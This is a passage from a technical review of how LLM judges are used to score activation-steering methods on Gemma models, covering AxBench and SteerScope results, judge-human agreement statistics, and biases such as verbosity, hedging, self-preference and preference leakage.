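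The split guards against choosing a factor that scored well only by chance, which would otherwise be a large problem with so few instructions. Suppose a response is equally likely to score 0 or 1.5 at each of the 14 factors, so every factor's true average is 0.75. On five instructions, the best of the 14 would average about 1.29 by chance. Reporting this figure would overstate the method's performance by more than 70%. On the five held-out instructions, the chosen factor would score 0.75 on average.

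*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* reports each concept's highest score over the steering factors, so its figures may partly reflect luck. Jørgensen and Hansen instead generated 20 responses at each strength and repeatedly split them into parts for choosing the strength and testing it, so the result depends less on any one division of the instructions. They describe choosing a strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues also chose a factor for each concept.

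A held-out test does not protect against the judge's own systematic errors. Suppose the judge gives flowery prose a concept score of 2 when a careful reader would give it 1, and stronger steering makes a model's prose more flowery. The selection step will then tend to pick a stronger factor. The answers to the five held-out instructions will be just as flowery, and the same judge will overrate them too.

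Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering factor in AxBench, so the judge scores one output for each test instruction. Wu and colleagues used judged scores to choose the training settings for fine-tuning, but prompting involves no training. Any advantage from tuning a method on the judge's scores therefore goes to the methods that prompting beat, which makes prompting's better results more convincing. The steering methods may lose some of that advantage to noise, because five responses are a weak basis for choosing among 14 factors and will sometimes lead to a poor choice.

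### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2, intervening at two layers in each. The figures below are average overall scores out of 2.

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
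| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept in its answers. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. DiffMean uses the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. The sparse autoencoder method adds the direction of the feature whose description supplied the concept.

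Prompting had the highest average score, but its lead depended heavily on the model. On the smaller Gemma at layer 10, it was only slightly ahead of ReFT-r1. On the larger Gemma, prompting scored over 1.0, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which would help prompting but not a method that adds a vector to the activations.

A response with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2, so these averages also limit the share of responses that can have avoided a zero on all three ratings. That share must be between 12% and 24% for DiffMean, between 8% and 17% for sparse autoencoders, and between 45% and 89% for prompting. Most responses from DiffMean and the sparse autoencoders therefore received a zero on at least one rating, even with a steering factor chosen for every concept.

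For every steering method, the instruct score fell steadily as the steering factor rose. The concept score rose with the factor in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text became too damaged to express anything. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruct score.

How the text is generated affects these scores too. Many steering studies penalise the model for repeating tokens, which can hide some of the damage that steering causes. Wu and colleagues used no such penalty in AxBench, because they wanted to match how people normally use language models. Fluency scores from AxBench are therefore not directly comparable with those from studies that suppressed repetition.

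The low score for sparse autoencoders has been the most disputed result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it partly reflects poor descriptions of the features, since a steering vector cannot produce a concept that its feature does not represent. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and kept only the best matches. With these features, sparse autoencoders scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. They add that prompting has a built-in advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

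HyperSteer is now the only steering method above prompting on the public leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain. It uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, and it averages 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting. However, HyperSteer has results only for layer 20 of each model, while the prompting average covers all four settings. On the two settings they share, prompting averages 0.903, so HyperSteer leads by about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2.

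### SteerScope adds tests that need no judge

AxBench uses two ratings, one for topic and one for fluency, to measure the harm done by steering. A steered model could score well on both and still become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with dangerous requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a set of tests for such side effects, and applies it to 23 methods on the same two Gemma models.

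SteerScope uses GPT-4o-mini to give the same three ratings as AxBench but changes the concept prompt. The judge is told to ignore fluency as well as grammar and coherence, and to give a 2 when the concept is "clearly and effectively incorporated", without requiring it to be natural as AxBench does. A clear but clumsy mention could therefore get a 2 in SteerScope and a 1 in AxBench. This change separates the concept score from fluency more cleanly, but concept scores from the two benchmarks are not quite on the same scale.

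SteerScope uses concept presence to measure the intended effect and 11 other measures to track side effects. Two of the 11 are the judge's instruct and fluency scores. Seven more come from tests with fixed scoring rules. These tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and social bias, and they include IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, and a two-choice version of TruthfulQA. A different judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores the last two, which are how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

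For each of 11 measures, SteerScope calculates how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered one, as a fraction of the measure's range, and then averages the results into a composite. A composite of 0.10 means performance fell by an average of 10% of the range. Each method's curve plots this composite against the concept score at every steering factor. Prompting has no steering factor, so it is a single point.

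No activation steering method had a point with both a higher concept score and smaller side effects than prompting, on either model. Some had stronger effects. The best example is A-PSR, which trains an intervention at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. It beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, and on the larger Gemma it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, but its composite side effect was 0.12.

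The judge's ratings show part of this trade-off. On 50 concepts with the smaller Gemma, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered the instruct score by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the instruct score by 0.11. The harmonic mean weights the two scores equally, so a method can score higher overall by giving up some of one for more of the other.

Prompting is therefore unbeaten on this trade-off, but someone who needs the strongest possible effect and can accept the damage might still prefer A-PSR. The result also depends on how much weight each side effect gets. SteerScope tested a million random sets of weights for each model, and prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weight was concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

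SteerScope chooses steering factors differently from AxBench. When it needs a single setting, it uses one factor per method for all concepts, chosen on all the evaluation prompts, with none held out. This may inflate the results somewhat, a limitation noted in the paper. The effect should be small, because each factor's average covers about 5,000 responses rather than five, and the main comparison uses the whole curve. Using one factor for every concept may also lower a method's scores when concepts need very different steering strengths.

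One of these fixed-factor tests prompted the models in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma, most methods added the concept about as well as in English, but the instruct score fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods reported. SteerScope subtracts the unsteered model's score in the same language, so any general difference in how strictly the judge rates that language cancels out.

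SteerScope uses tests with fixed scoring rules, so its account of side effects depends much less on a judge than AxBench's does. Its measure of the intended effect still depends on a judge, because the concept score in every comparison comes from GPT-4o-mini alone.

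## How closely do judges agree with people on altered text?

AxBench and SteerScope both use GPT-4o-mini for the concept score, and the evidence that people would score the same texts similarly comes from one small check. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Wu and colleagues had five participants each score 30 steered outputs from six methods on the larger Gemma model. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 between human raters and 0.58 between the judge and the raters.

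Thirty texts per person is too few for a precise estimate. If all five people scored the same 30 outputs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 would run from about 0.28 to 0.78. With 150 different outputs, it would run from about 0.46 to 0.68, but there must have been fewer, because a correlation between people requires some outputs to have more than one rater. Thirty outputs spread evenly would also be only five per method, too few to show whether the judge scored one method more leniently than another. A single correlation also can't show whether the judge did better on concept presence, relevance or fluency.

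SteerScope relies on this check instead of running its own, but it rewords the concept prompt and runs the judge at temperature 0 instead of the 1.0 that Wu and colleagues used. It also scores outputs from a smaller Gemma model and answers to prompts in four other languages. The lower temperature should make the judge less noisy, and the other changes may do no harm, but the 0.58 was not measured under these conditions.

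### Agreement differs by property

Macocco and colleagues ran a much larger check on the judge OLMo2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They rated 1,200 outputs from models conditioned to mention a concept and 200 from models conditioned to avoid toxic language. They followed the judge's instructions and did not know which model or method had produced each text.

| Property | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart | Weighted kappa |
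|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept presence | 992 (84%) | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Instruction following | 817 (69%) | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 1,004 (85%) | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Toxicity removal | 172 (86%) | 28 | 0 | 0.86 |

Going by kappa, the judge was better at recognising concepts than at rating fluency. Yet its ratings were on average closer to the human ones for fluency (0.17 points away) than for concept presence (0.21 points). The two measures disagree because a linearly weighted kappa compares the observed distance with the distance expected by chance:

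κ = 1 − (average observed distance) / (average distance expected by chance)

The published figures imply a chance distance of about 0.96 points for concept presence but only 0.44 for fluency. The fluency ratings must therefore have been clustered, most likely at the top of the scale. For example, a sample with 81% of texts rated 2, 12% rated 1 and 7% rated 0 would also give a chance distance of 0.44. The lower kappa for fluency mainly reflects this smaller variation in the sample, so it is weak evidence that the judge is worse at rating fluency.

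For instruction following, by contrast, over half of the one-point disagreements (176 texts) were cases where the human rating was 1 and the judge's was 2. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the model defined what a belief is. The raters considered this a poor response to the instruction, while the judge considered it clearly relevant. The judge's rating is easy to defend under AxBench's wording, which covers only whether the text is on topic.

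Macocco and colleagues note that, after accounting for this mismatch, agreement is close to that for the other properties. Counting the 176 texts as matches raises exact agreement from 69% to 84%. But the disagreement is always in the same direction, so it could distort a comparison between methods. Suppose an unaltered model gives many of these definitions and a heavily steered one produces off-topic text. The judge's average then falls from 2 towards 0, while the human average falls only from 1 towards 0, so the judge's scores overstate the damage.

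For toxicity removal, the judge often returned no instruction score, because its safety training made it refuse. If it refused most often on the most toxic texts, an average over the remaining scores would leave out many of the intervention's failures.

How well a judge recognises a concept also depends on how the researchers define it. Macocco and colleagues used everyday concepts with one-word names, such as "carrot" or "red", so the kappa of 0.78 may not carry over to AxBench's vaguer descriptions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that defines each target at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest target is an enthusiastic tone, the next is celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is the word "hooray". A program could check for "hooray", but two careful readers could disagree about whether a tone is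 enthusiastic. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered toward one of two alternatives, such as sports or business news, which leaves much less to interpret. A single agreement figure for "concept presence" can therefore cover tasks of very different difficulty.

Some of the highest agreement comes from work on model editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on 100 answers to questions that require combining several facts. The Pearson correlation was 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency, and the judge's average scores were within 0.05 points of the human averages.

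For fluency, however, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the texts, was lower, at 0.75. This gap can arise when a few very bad texts pull the Pearson correlation up while the judge and the raters order the many good ones differently. The paper also cites very small p-values as a sign of the judge's reliability, but these only rule out a correlation of zero. With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.2 would pass the usual significance test.

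### Ranking conditions and ranking texts

A judge can show that steering worked even if its scores for individual outputs are unreliable. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studies models steered to explain things through analogies. Fifteen paid raters scored the analogies for 30 concepts under three conditions: a literal explanation, a steered one and one from a model prompted to use analogies. The raters did not know how each text had been produced, and they used the same rubric as the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

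The raters' average scores were 3.80 for prompting, 3.16 for steering and 1.32 for literal text, which is the same order the judge gave. Across the 90 combinations of concept and condition, the Spearman correlation between judge and raters was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.76). The raters' scores also correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with its fluency or instruction scores. This is useful evidence that the judge was responding to the analogies and not just to good writing. Other studies could easily run the same comparison.

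Much of the 0.66 could still come from the large gap between literal text and the rest. Suppose the human scores within each condition have a standard deviation of one point. A judge that gave every text the average human score for its condition would then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.72 with the raters, even though it could not tell a good steered analogy from a bad one.

The results for separate models fit this explanation. The correlation was 0.81 for Qwen, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.50 for Llama. The paper attributes Llama's low correlation to its weak steering effect, which left the outputs more alike. A judge validated on a large effect may therefore be much less informative when the effect is small. It may also work poorly for choosing a steering factor, because neighbouring settings often produce similar text.

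Testing whether a judge ranks methods correctly requires enough methods. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares average scores for five unaltered models. The judge's coherence scores had rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 with two of the human criteria, and neither was statistically significant. With only five models, only a perfect match in rank order would have been significant. The judge followed the broad human trend, but its scores differed in size from the human ones, so even a correct ranking would not have guaranteed the right size of effect.

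### When people disagree with each other

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work that participants had produced with chatbots, and their ratings correlated at only 0.23 to 0.39, depending on the task. The paper calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for a judge on such subjective rubrics, but a judge can agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini had already matched human agreement in the AxBench check, scoring 0.58 against 0.57 between people.

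Suppose each person's rating is an opinion that all the raters share plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. The correlation between two raters, r, is then the share of the variation in one person's ratings that comes from the shared opinion. A judge that matched the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single rater at

√r

When r is 0.57, this is about 0.75, so a judge at 0.58 still has considerable room to improve.

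The same model estimates how closely the judge followed the shared opinion. If 0.58 is the judge's correlation with one rater at a time, the estimate is 0.58 / 0.75, or about 0.77, almost the same as a typical rater's correlation with the shared opinion, 0.75. If 0.58 is instead the judge's correlation with the average of five people, the estimate is only 0.62, because averaging removes much of the personal error. The published pair of numbers could therefore mean that the judge was as good as a typical rater or that it was clearly worse.

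Comparing a judge with an average of human ratings can also make the judge look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the average of 16 expert raters, and it matched that average better than pairs of experts matched each other. The paper concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another, but the judge had the easier comparison because an average of 16 people is much less noisy than one person.

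*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) uses a fairer test, comparing each of 36 participants with the average of the others, and a GPT-5 judge with the group's average. The judge's correlation was higher than that of 29 participants. The paper also estimates that it would take about two people to match the group's average as well as the judge did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, but averaging several language-model judges helped only a little, perhaps because their errors were less independent than people's.

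These shared errors are one reason why a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may still be wrong. Two people whose scores correlate at 0.57 may have different biases, many of which average out across a panel. A single judge applies the same biases to every response, so scoring more responses doesn't remove them.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. Researchers can settle a dispute about truthfulness by checking the facts, but fluency has no such outside standard, because a text is fluent if competent readers find that it reads well. When readers differ, a judge can at best predict their average response, and researchers should specify which readers they mean. Raters may have almost no shared opinion about a concept as loose as AxBench's "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

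*Play Favorites* (2025) finds that on ordinary text, language-model judges' scores correlate better with human ratings for properties on which people agree more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper infers that the same properties are hard for people and language models to judge. That may be right, but noisy human ratings would produce the same pattern even if a judge were equally accurate on every property. A low correlation on fluency may reflect a poor judge or inconsistent raters, and only repeated human ratings of the same texts can show which.

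### Who rates the texts, and which texts

The main checks on altered text differ widely in design and use different statistics, so the last column of the table below is not a ranking.

| Study | Texts | Raters | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 30 per rater | Five participants | Pearson 0.58 |
| Macocco and colleagues | 1,200, plus 200 for toxicity | The paper's authors | Weighted kappa 0.46–0.86 |
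| *From Geometry to Behavior* | 90 averaged ratings | 15 paid raters | Spearman 0.66 |
| *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* | 100 | Human raters using the judge's rubric | Pearson 0.86–0.88 |
| *MetaSteer* | 50 | One annotator | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |

Researchers who rate their own outputs know the rubric well, which reduces careless mistakes. When Macocco and colleagues all rated the same 30 extra texts, their average weighted kappa was 0.82. But they had worked on the study together and may share assumptions that outside readers would not. They divided the main sample among themselves, so each text had only one human rating, and there was no second rating to help settle disagreements with the judge. Hiding where a text came from also works less well with expert raters, because someone who knows that steering causes repetition can often guess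 which texts were steered.

*MetaSteer* has the same problem because it used a single annotator, and its sample is smaller. With 50 outputs, an intraclass correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.82, which spans modest to strong agreement. The 94% agreement reported in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* is also based on one annotator.

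Raters should give their own score before they see the judge's. Suppose a judge and an independent rater would agree on 80% of texts. If the rater sees the judge's verdict first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, measured agreement rises to 90% although the judge is no better. Hiding which texts were steered does not prevent this, because the rater can still be influenced by the judge's score. The risk is greatest for borderline texts, where a plausible explanation from the judge could easily change the rater's mind.

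The sample must also include text that is difficult to judge. If 5% of outputs are badly broken, a random sample of 50 will usually contain two or three, and about one sample in thirteen will contain none. A sample taken only at the best steering factor may contain even fewer. But AxBench's judge scores outputs at all 14 factors to choose the best one, so its errors on gibberish could affect the choice without appearing in the validation. Sampling a fixed number of texts at each steering factor would avoid this problem.

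Researchers who report only one overall correlation can miss the error that matters most, even with a large, varied sample. A judge could rank texts well within each condition and still score every steered text half a point too high, which would directly distort the measured effect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* shows how to look for such an error. Its judge scored GPT models' work 0.33 points above the human raters and Claude models' work 0.15 points above them, a difference of 0.18 points that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

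Researchers can make the same comparison between steered and unsteered outputs. Wang and colleagues' expert ratings of adaptive activation steering allow this for truthfulness, and Li and colleagues' blind ratings of ITI also covered both conditions. For concept presence and fluency, the published agreement figures mostly combine the two conditions, so readers cannot tell whether a judge's error cancels when one condition's average score is subtracted from the other's.

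### A judge can be consistent and still disagree with people

Some researchers run a judge several times and treat stable scores as a sign of quality. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this assumption with two small open models as judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and covered factual questions, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the judges' scores.

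| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. Averaging three runs of Llama made almost no difference, because the three scores were nearly always the same. The last two rows of the table imply that about 92% of Llama's total error, and about 76% of Qwen's, came from scores that were too high.

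Disagreement among the nine human raters cannot explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. That is very high for open-ended text, and it may be because GPT-2's answers varied so much in quality that they were easy to grade. If so, the judges failed on texts that people found easy.

The experiment used GPT-2 without steering, but a model that small often writes poor text, so the result is relevant to damaged outputs. A judge that scores poor text too highly will consistently understate how much an intervention harms fluency or usefulness.

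The result may not hold for stronger judges. Macocco and colleagues consider their three kinds of judged score reliable only when very large models produce them, and their own judge had about four times as many parameters as Tiwari's. But small judges are still in use. SteerScope uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model of the same size as Tiwari's less accurate judge, to decide whether steered models refuse requests. That judge may well be adequate, because recognising a refusal is easier than grading an answer out of 100, but identical verdicts on repeated runs would not show that it is.

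## When does a judge's preference for a style distort the measured effect?

A judge's bias cancels out of a comparison only if it is equal on both sides. If it is unequal, we can use simple algebra to calculate how much it distorts the measured effect.

### When errors shrink an effect and when they create one

Take a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on a property such as truthfulness. Let p be the share of texts that really have the property, s the judge's hit rate (the share of those texts it marks "yes") and f its false-positive rate (the share of the other texts it also marks "yes"). The share of all texts marked "yes" is then

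q = ps + (1 − p)f

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) starts from the same two error rates and points out that q is generally a biased estimate of p unless the judge is perfect. The bias does less harm in a comparison. If s and f are the same for unaltered text (0) and altered text (1), then

q₁ − q₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(s − f)

Suppose a judge marks 90% of true successes and 10% of true failures as successes, and these rates are the same for altered and unaltered outputs. A real gain of 20 percentage points will then appear as 16 on average. The judge understates the effect but doesn't create one on average where none exists, and the sign is right as long as it marks true successes as successes more often than true failures.

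It can if the intervention changes f. Imagine that steering makes a model's answers more hedged without making them more truthful, and that the judge is easier to fool with hedged wording. The true rate p stays at 0.50 and the hit rate at 0.90, but f rises from 0.10 to 0.20:

before: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50

after: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55

The score rises by five points with no real gain. The same change in f could also hide harm. If the share of true answers had fallen to 43%, the score would have stayed at about 0.50.

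When both error rates can change, the measured difference has three parts:

q₁ − q₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(s₁ − f₁) + p₀(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − p₀)(f₁ − f₀)

The first part is the real effect, reduced by the judge's errors. The other two come entirely from the change in those errors. A rise in f matters most when few of the unaltered texts had the property, as is usual when researchers steer a model toward an unrelated concept. If 5% of the unaltered texts contained the concept, the same rise in f would add 9.5 points.

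With 10,000 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points, so the false five-point gain would look highly statistically significant. A researcher who knows s and f for each condition can solve the equation for p, but estimating them requires human labels from both conditions.

Error rates differ between sources of text. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals built from GPT-5.2's raw verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always contained the true win rate, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same model, the intervals never contained the true win rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between the models being compared, and treats a large difference as a strong warning against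 using one set of error rates for both.

### Length

Judges' supposed preference for long answers is the best-known style bias, but recent measurements of it disagree. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they contrast with the large effects reported in 2023. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead added the same harmless filler text to answers from LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

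The two scales are not comparable, but the designs help explain the disagreement. Answers that are naturally long differ from short ones in many ways, so a judge's dislike of something else in them could offset its preference for length. Padding isolates length much better, and it also more closely resembles an intervention that makes a model say the same thing in more words, as ITI did when it turned bare names into full sentences.

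Fine-tuning on long answers and prompting for step-by-step reasoning also lengthen text. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* tested whether length explains the higher TruthfulQA score a model gets when asked to reason before answering. A variant that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences still scored 14 points higher, though its answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for ordinary answers, so length can't explain that gain. In the same study, a learned adapter's one-point gain halved on answers of matched length and became a loss when refusals were excluded.

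AxBench's 128-token limit reduces the distortion from a judge's preference about answer length. Many answers already reach the limit, so an intervention can still make answers shorter but not much longer.

### Vague answers, hedging and refusals

Thakur and colleagues provide direct evidence that f depends on how a wrong answer is written. They sorted the errors in a small Llama model's 900 answers to trivia questions, then counted how many wrong answers two strong judges of the time had caught. The table converts their figures into false-positive rates.

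| Kind of wrong answer | GPT-4 Turbo accepted | Llama-3 70B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Gives only part of the answer | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Other, such as "I do not know" | 80% | 60% |

The last row rests on about a dozen answers at most, but the first two rows differ enormously. A judge's overall f is an average over such categories, so it changes when their proportions change. If an intervention turned a tenth of a model's definite errors into partial answers, GPT-4 Turbo's f would rise by about six points. These judges date from 2024 and newer ones may well be stricter, but it isn't safe to assume that one false-positive rate covers both blunt and vague text.

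Thakur and colleagues estimated that when GPT-4 Turbo fails to apply the grading standard properly, it marks the answer correct about 69% of the time. For Llama-3 70B, the figure is about 90%. Anything that makes answers harder to grade will therefore tend to make these judges accept more wrong answers.

An incomplete answer differs somewhat from a hedged one, and the evidence on tone is more indirect. GPT-judge marked qualified but true answers false. This error lowers s, the opposite direction to the worked example, so hedging could hide a real gain. Because the direction of the bias depends on the judge, researchers have to measure it for the one they use.

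Interventions meant to improve truthfulness are the most likely to make a model cautious. One example is contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions from a stronger one's. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, judged truthfulness rose from 84% to 93% as the strength of contrastive decoding increased, but informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. TruthfulQA counts refusals as truthful, so the judge is correct to pass them, but when caution takes this form, the higher truth score is misleading in much the same way as a rise in f.

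### Naming the concept and repeating it

A concept judge might reward a text for containing the concept's name or usual vocabulary, and miss the same idea in other words. AxBench's validation cannot rule this out. Wu and colleagues included a classifier that only counts words, and it separated texts with and without the concept almost as well as the judge did, scoring 0.914 against the judge's 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. Those texts are therefore a poor test of whether the judge recognises a concept expressed indirectly. Wu and colleagues also note that their concept descriptions tend to describe individual tokens more than abstract themes, so a text can easily score well by mentioning the concept literally.

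Steering vectors may well make a model mention the target concept explicitly, since they push on the same activations that determine the next word, but other methods can be subtler. *MetaSteer* had judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score outputs from several of AxBench's methods and from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.83 for fine-tuning with LoRA but only 0.33 for DPO. *MetaSteer* suggests that DPO conveys concepts more subtly, which makes them harder to score. Alpha can also fall because a method's outputs are all alike, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. If this explanation is right, judges miss the concept more often when a method is subtle, and the comparison favours blunt methods. In AxBench, that would mostly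 have helped the steering vectors, which still scored lower than prompting.

Steering too hard often makes a model repeat itself. If the judge detects the repetition, the fluency rating should fall and lower AxBench's overall score. A study that reports only the concept score lacks this check, because a text in which "wedding" appears forty times still contains the concept.

It is less certain how well judges notice broken outputs. When Thakur and colleagues submitted an answer that merely repeated the question, their judges mostly rejected it, but some, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Looping text is a different kind of failure, but any steering study could easily run a similar test with its own broken outputs.

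### Text from the judge's own model family

A judge may favour models from its own family because their answers are better, so researchers have to separate family preference from quality to measure it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgments of the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that needs no reference scores. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges compared answers from every pair of those families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. This produced 9,312 verdicts, and no judge scored its own text.

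Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three, while Yi's won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the rest. All four families' answers won more often under a judge from the same family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. The more obvious method, comparing how a judge rates its own family with how it rates the others, made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not biased at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

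Judges' preference for text from models in their own family barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, overall similarity of style and human verdicts, although the similarity measure would miss details such as bullet points or hedging. On average, judges gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text. When the researchers added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the preference shrank by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference, since a third factor could produce both.

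Not every judge favors its own outputs. The same kind of calculation in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives gains of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but a loss of 2.8 for Qwen. *Play Favorites* controls for quality and finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrates its own. Researchers therefore can't apply a ready-made correction for a pairing such as Qwen judging Qwen.

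In a steering study, the altered and unaltered outputs normally come from the same model, so a judge's fixed preference for that model's family affects both sets of scores equally and cancels when they are compared. It doesn't cancel if the intervention makes the text more or less like the judge's own, which is most likely when the intervention trains the model on text the judge wrote.

### When one model writes the training data and judges the results

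To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% would mean that each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. When the students were copies of Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still have been biased, because the score only detects bias on which the judges differ. If they prefer similar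 styles, each would favour both students and the score would be near zero.

How the student learned from the judge made a large difference.

| Student's method of learning | What the judge had supplied | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30,000 written answers | 23.6% |
| DPO | Choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | Four written answers | −2.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues attribute DPO's low score to the way it learns from pairs. A simpler explanation may be that the judge only chose between answers in that condition, so less of the judge's own writing reached the student.

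The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' text, so hiding its source would not have prevented the bias. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before judging to find out what the judges were responding to. For GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, rewriting the format cut it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%. The last result suggests that part of every reduction came from passing the text through a third model. The reductions were much smaller for Llama and Gemini, leaving much of the preference in place.

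AxBench also used one model, GPT-4o-mini, both to write training data and to judge the steered outputs. The training data included 72 responses containing each concept, and the methods AxBench compares depend on those responses to very different degrees.

| Method | Use of GPT-4o-mini's responses | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes on them | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes on them | 0.615 |
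| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction on them | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains one vector on them | 0.026 |
| DiffMean | Averages the model's activations on them | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 0.165 |
| Prompting | None | 0.894 |

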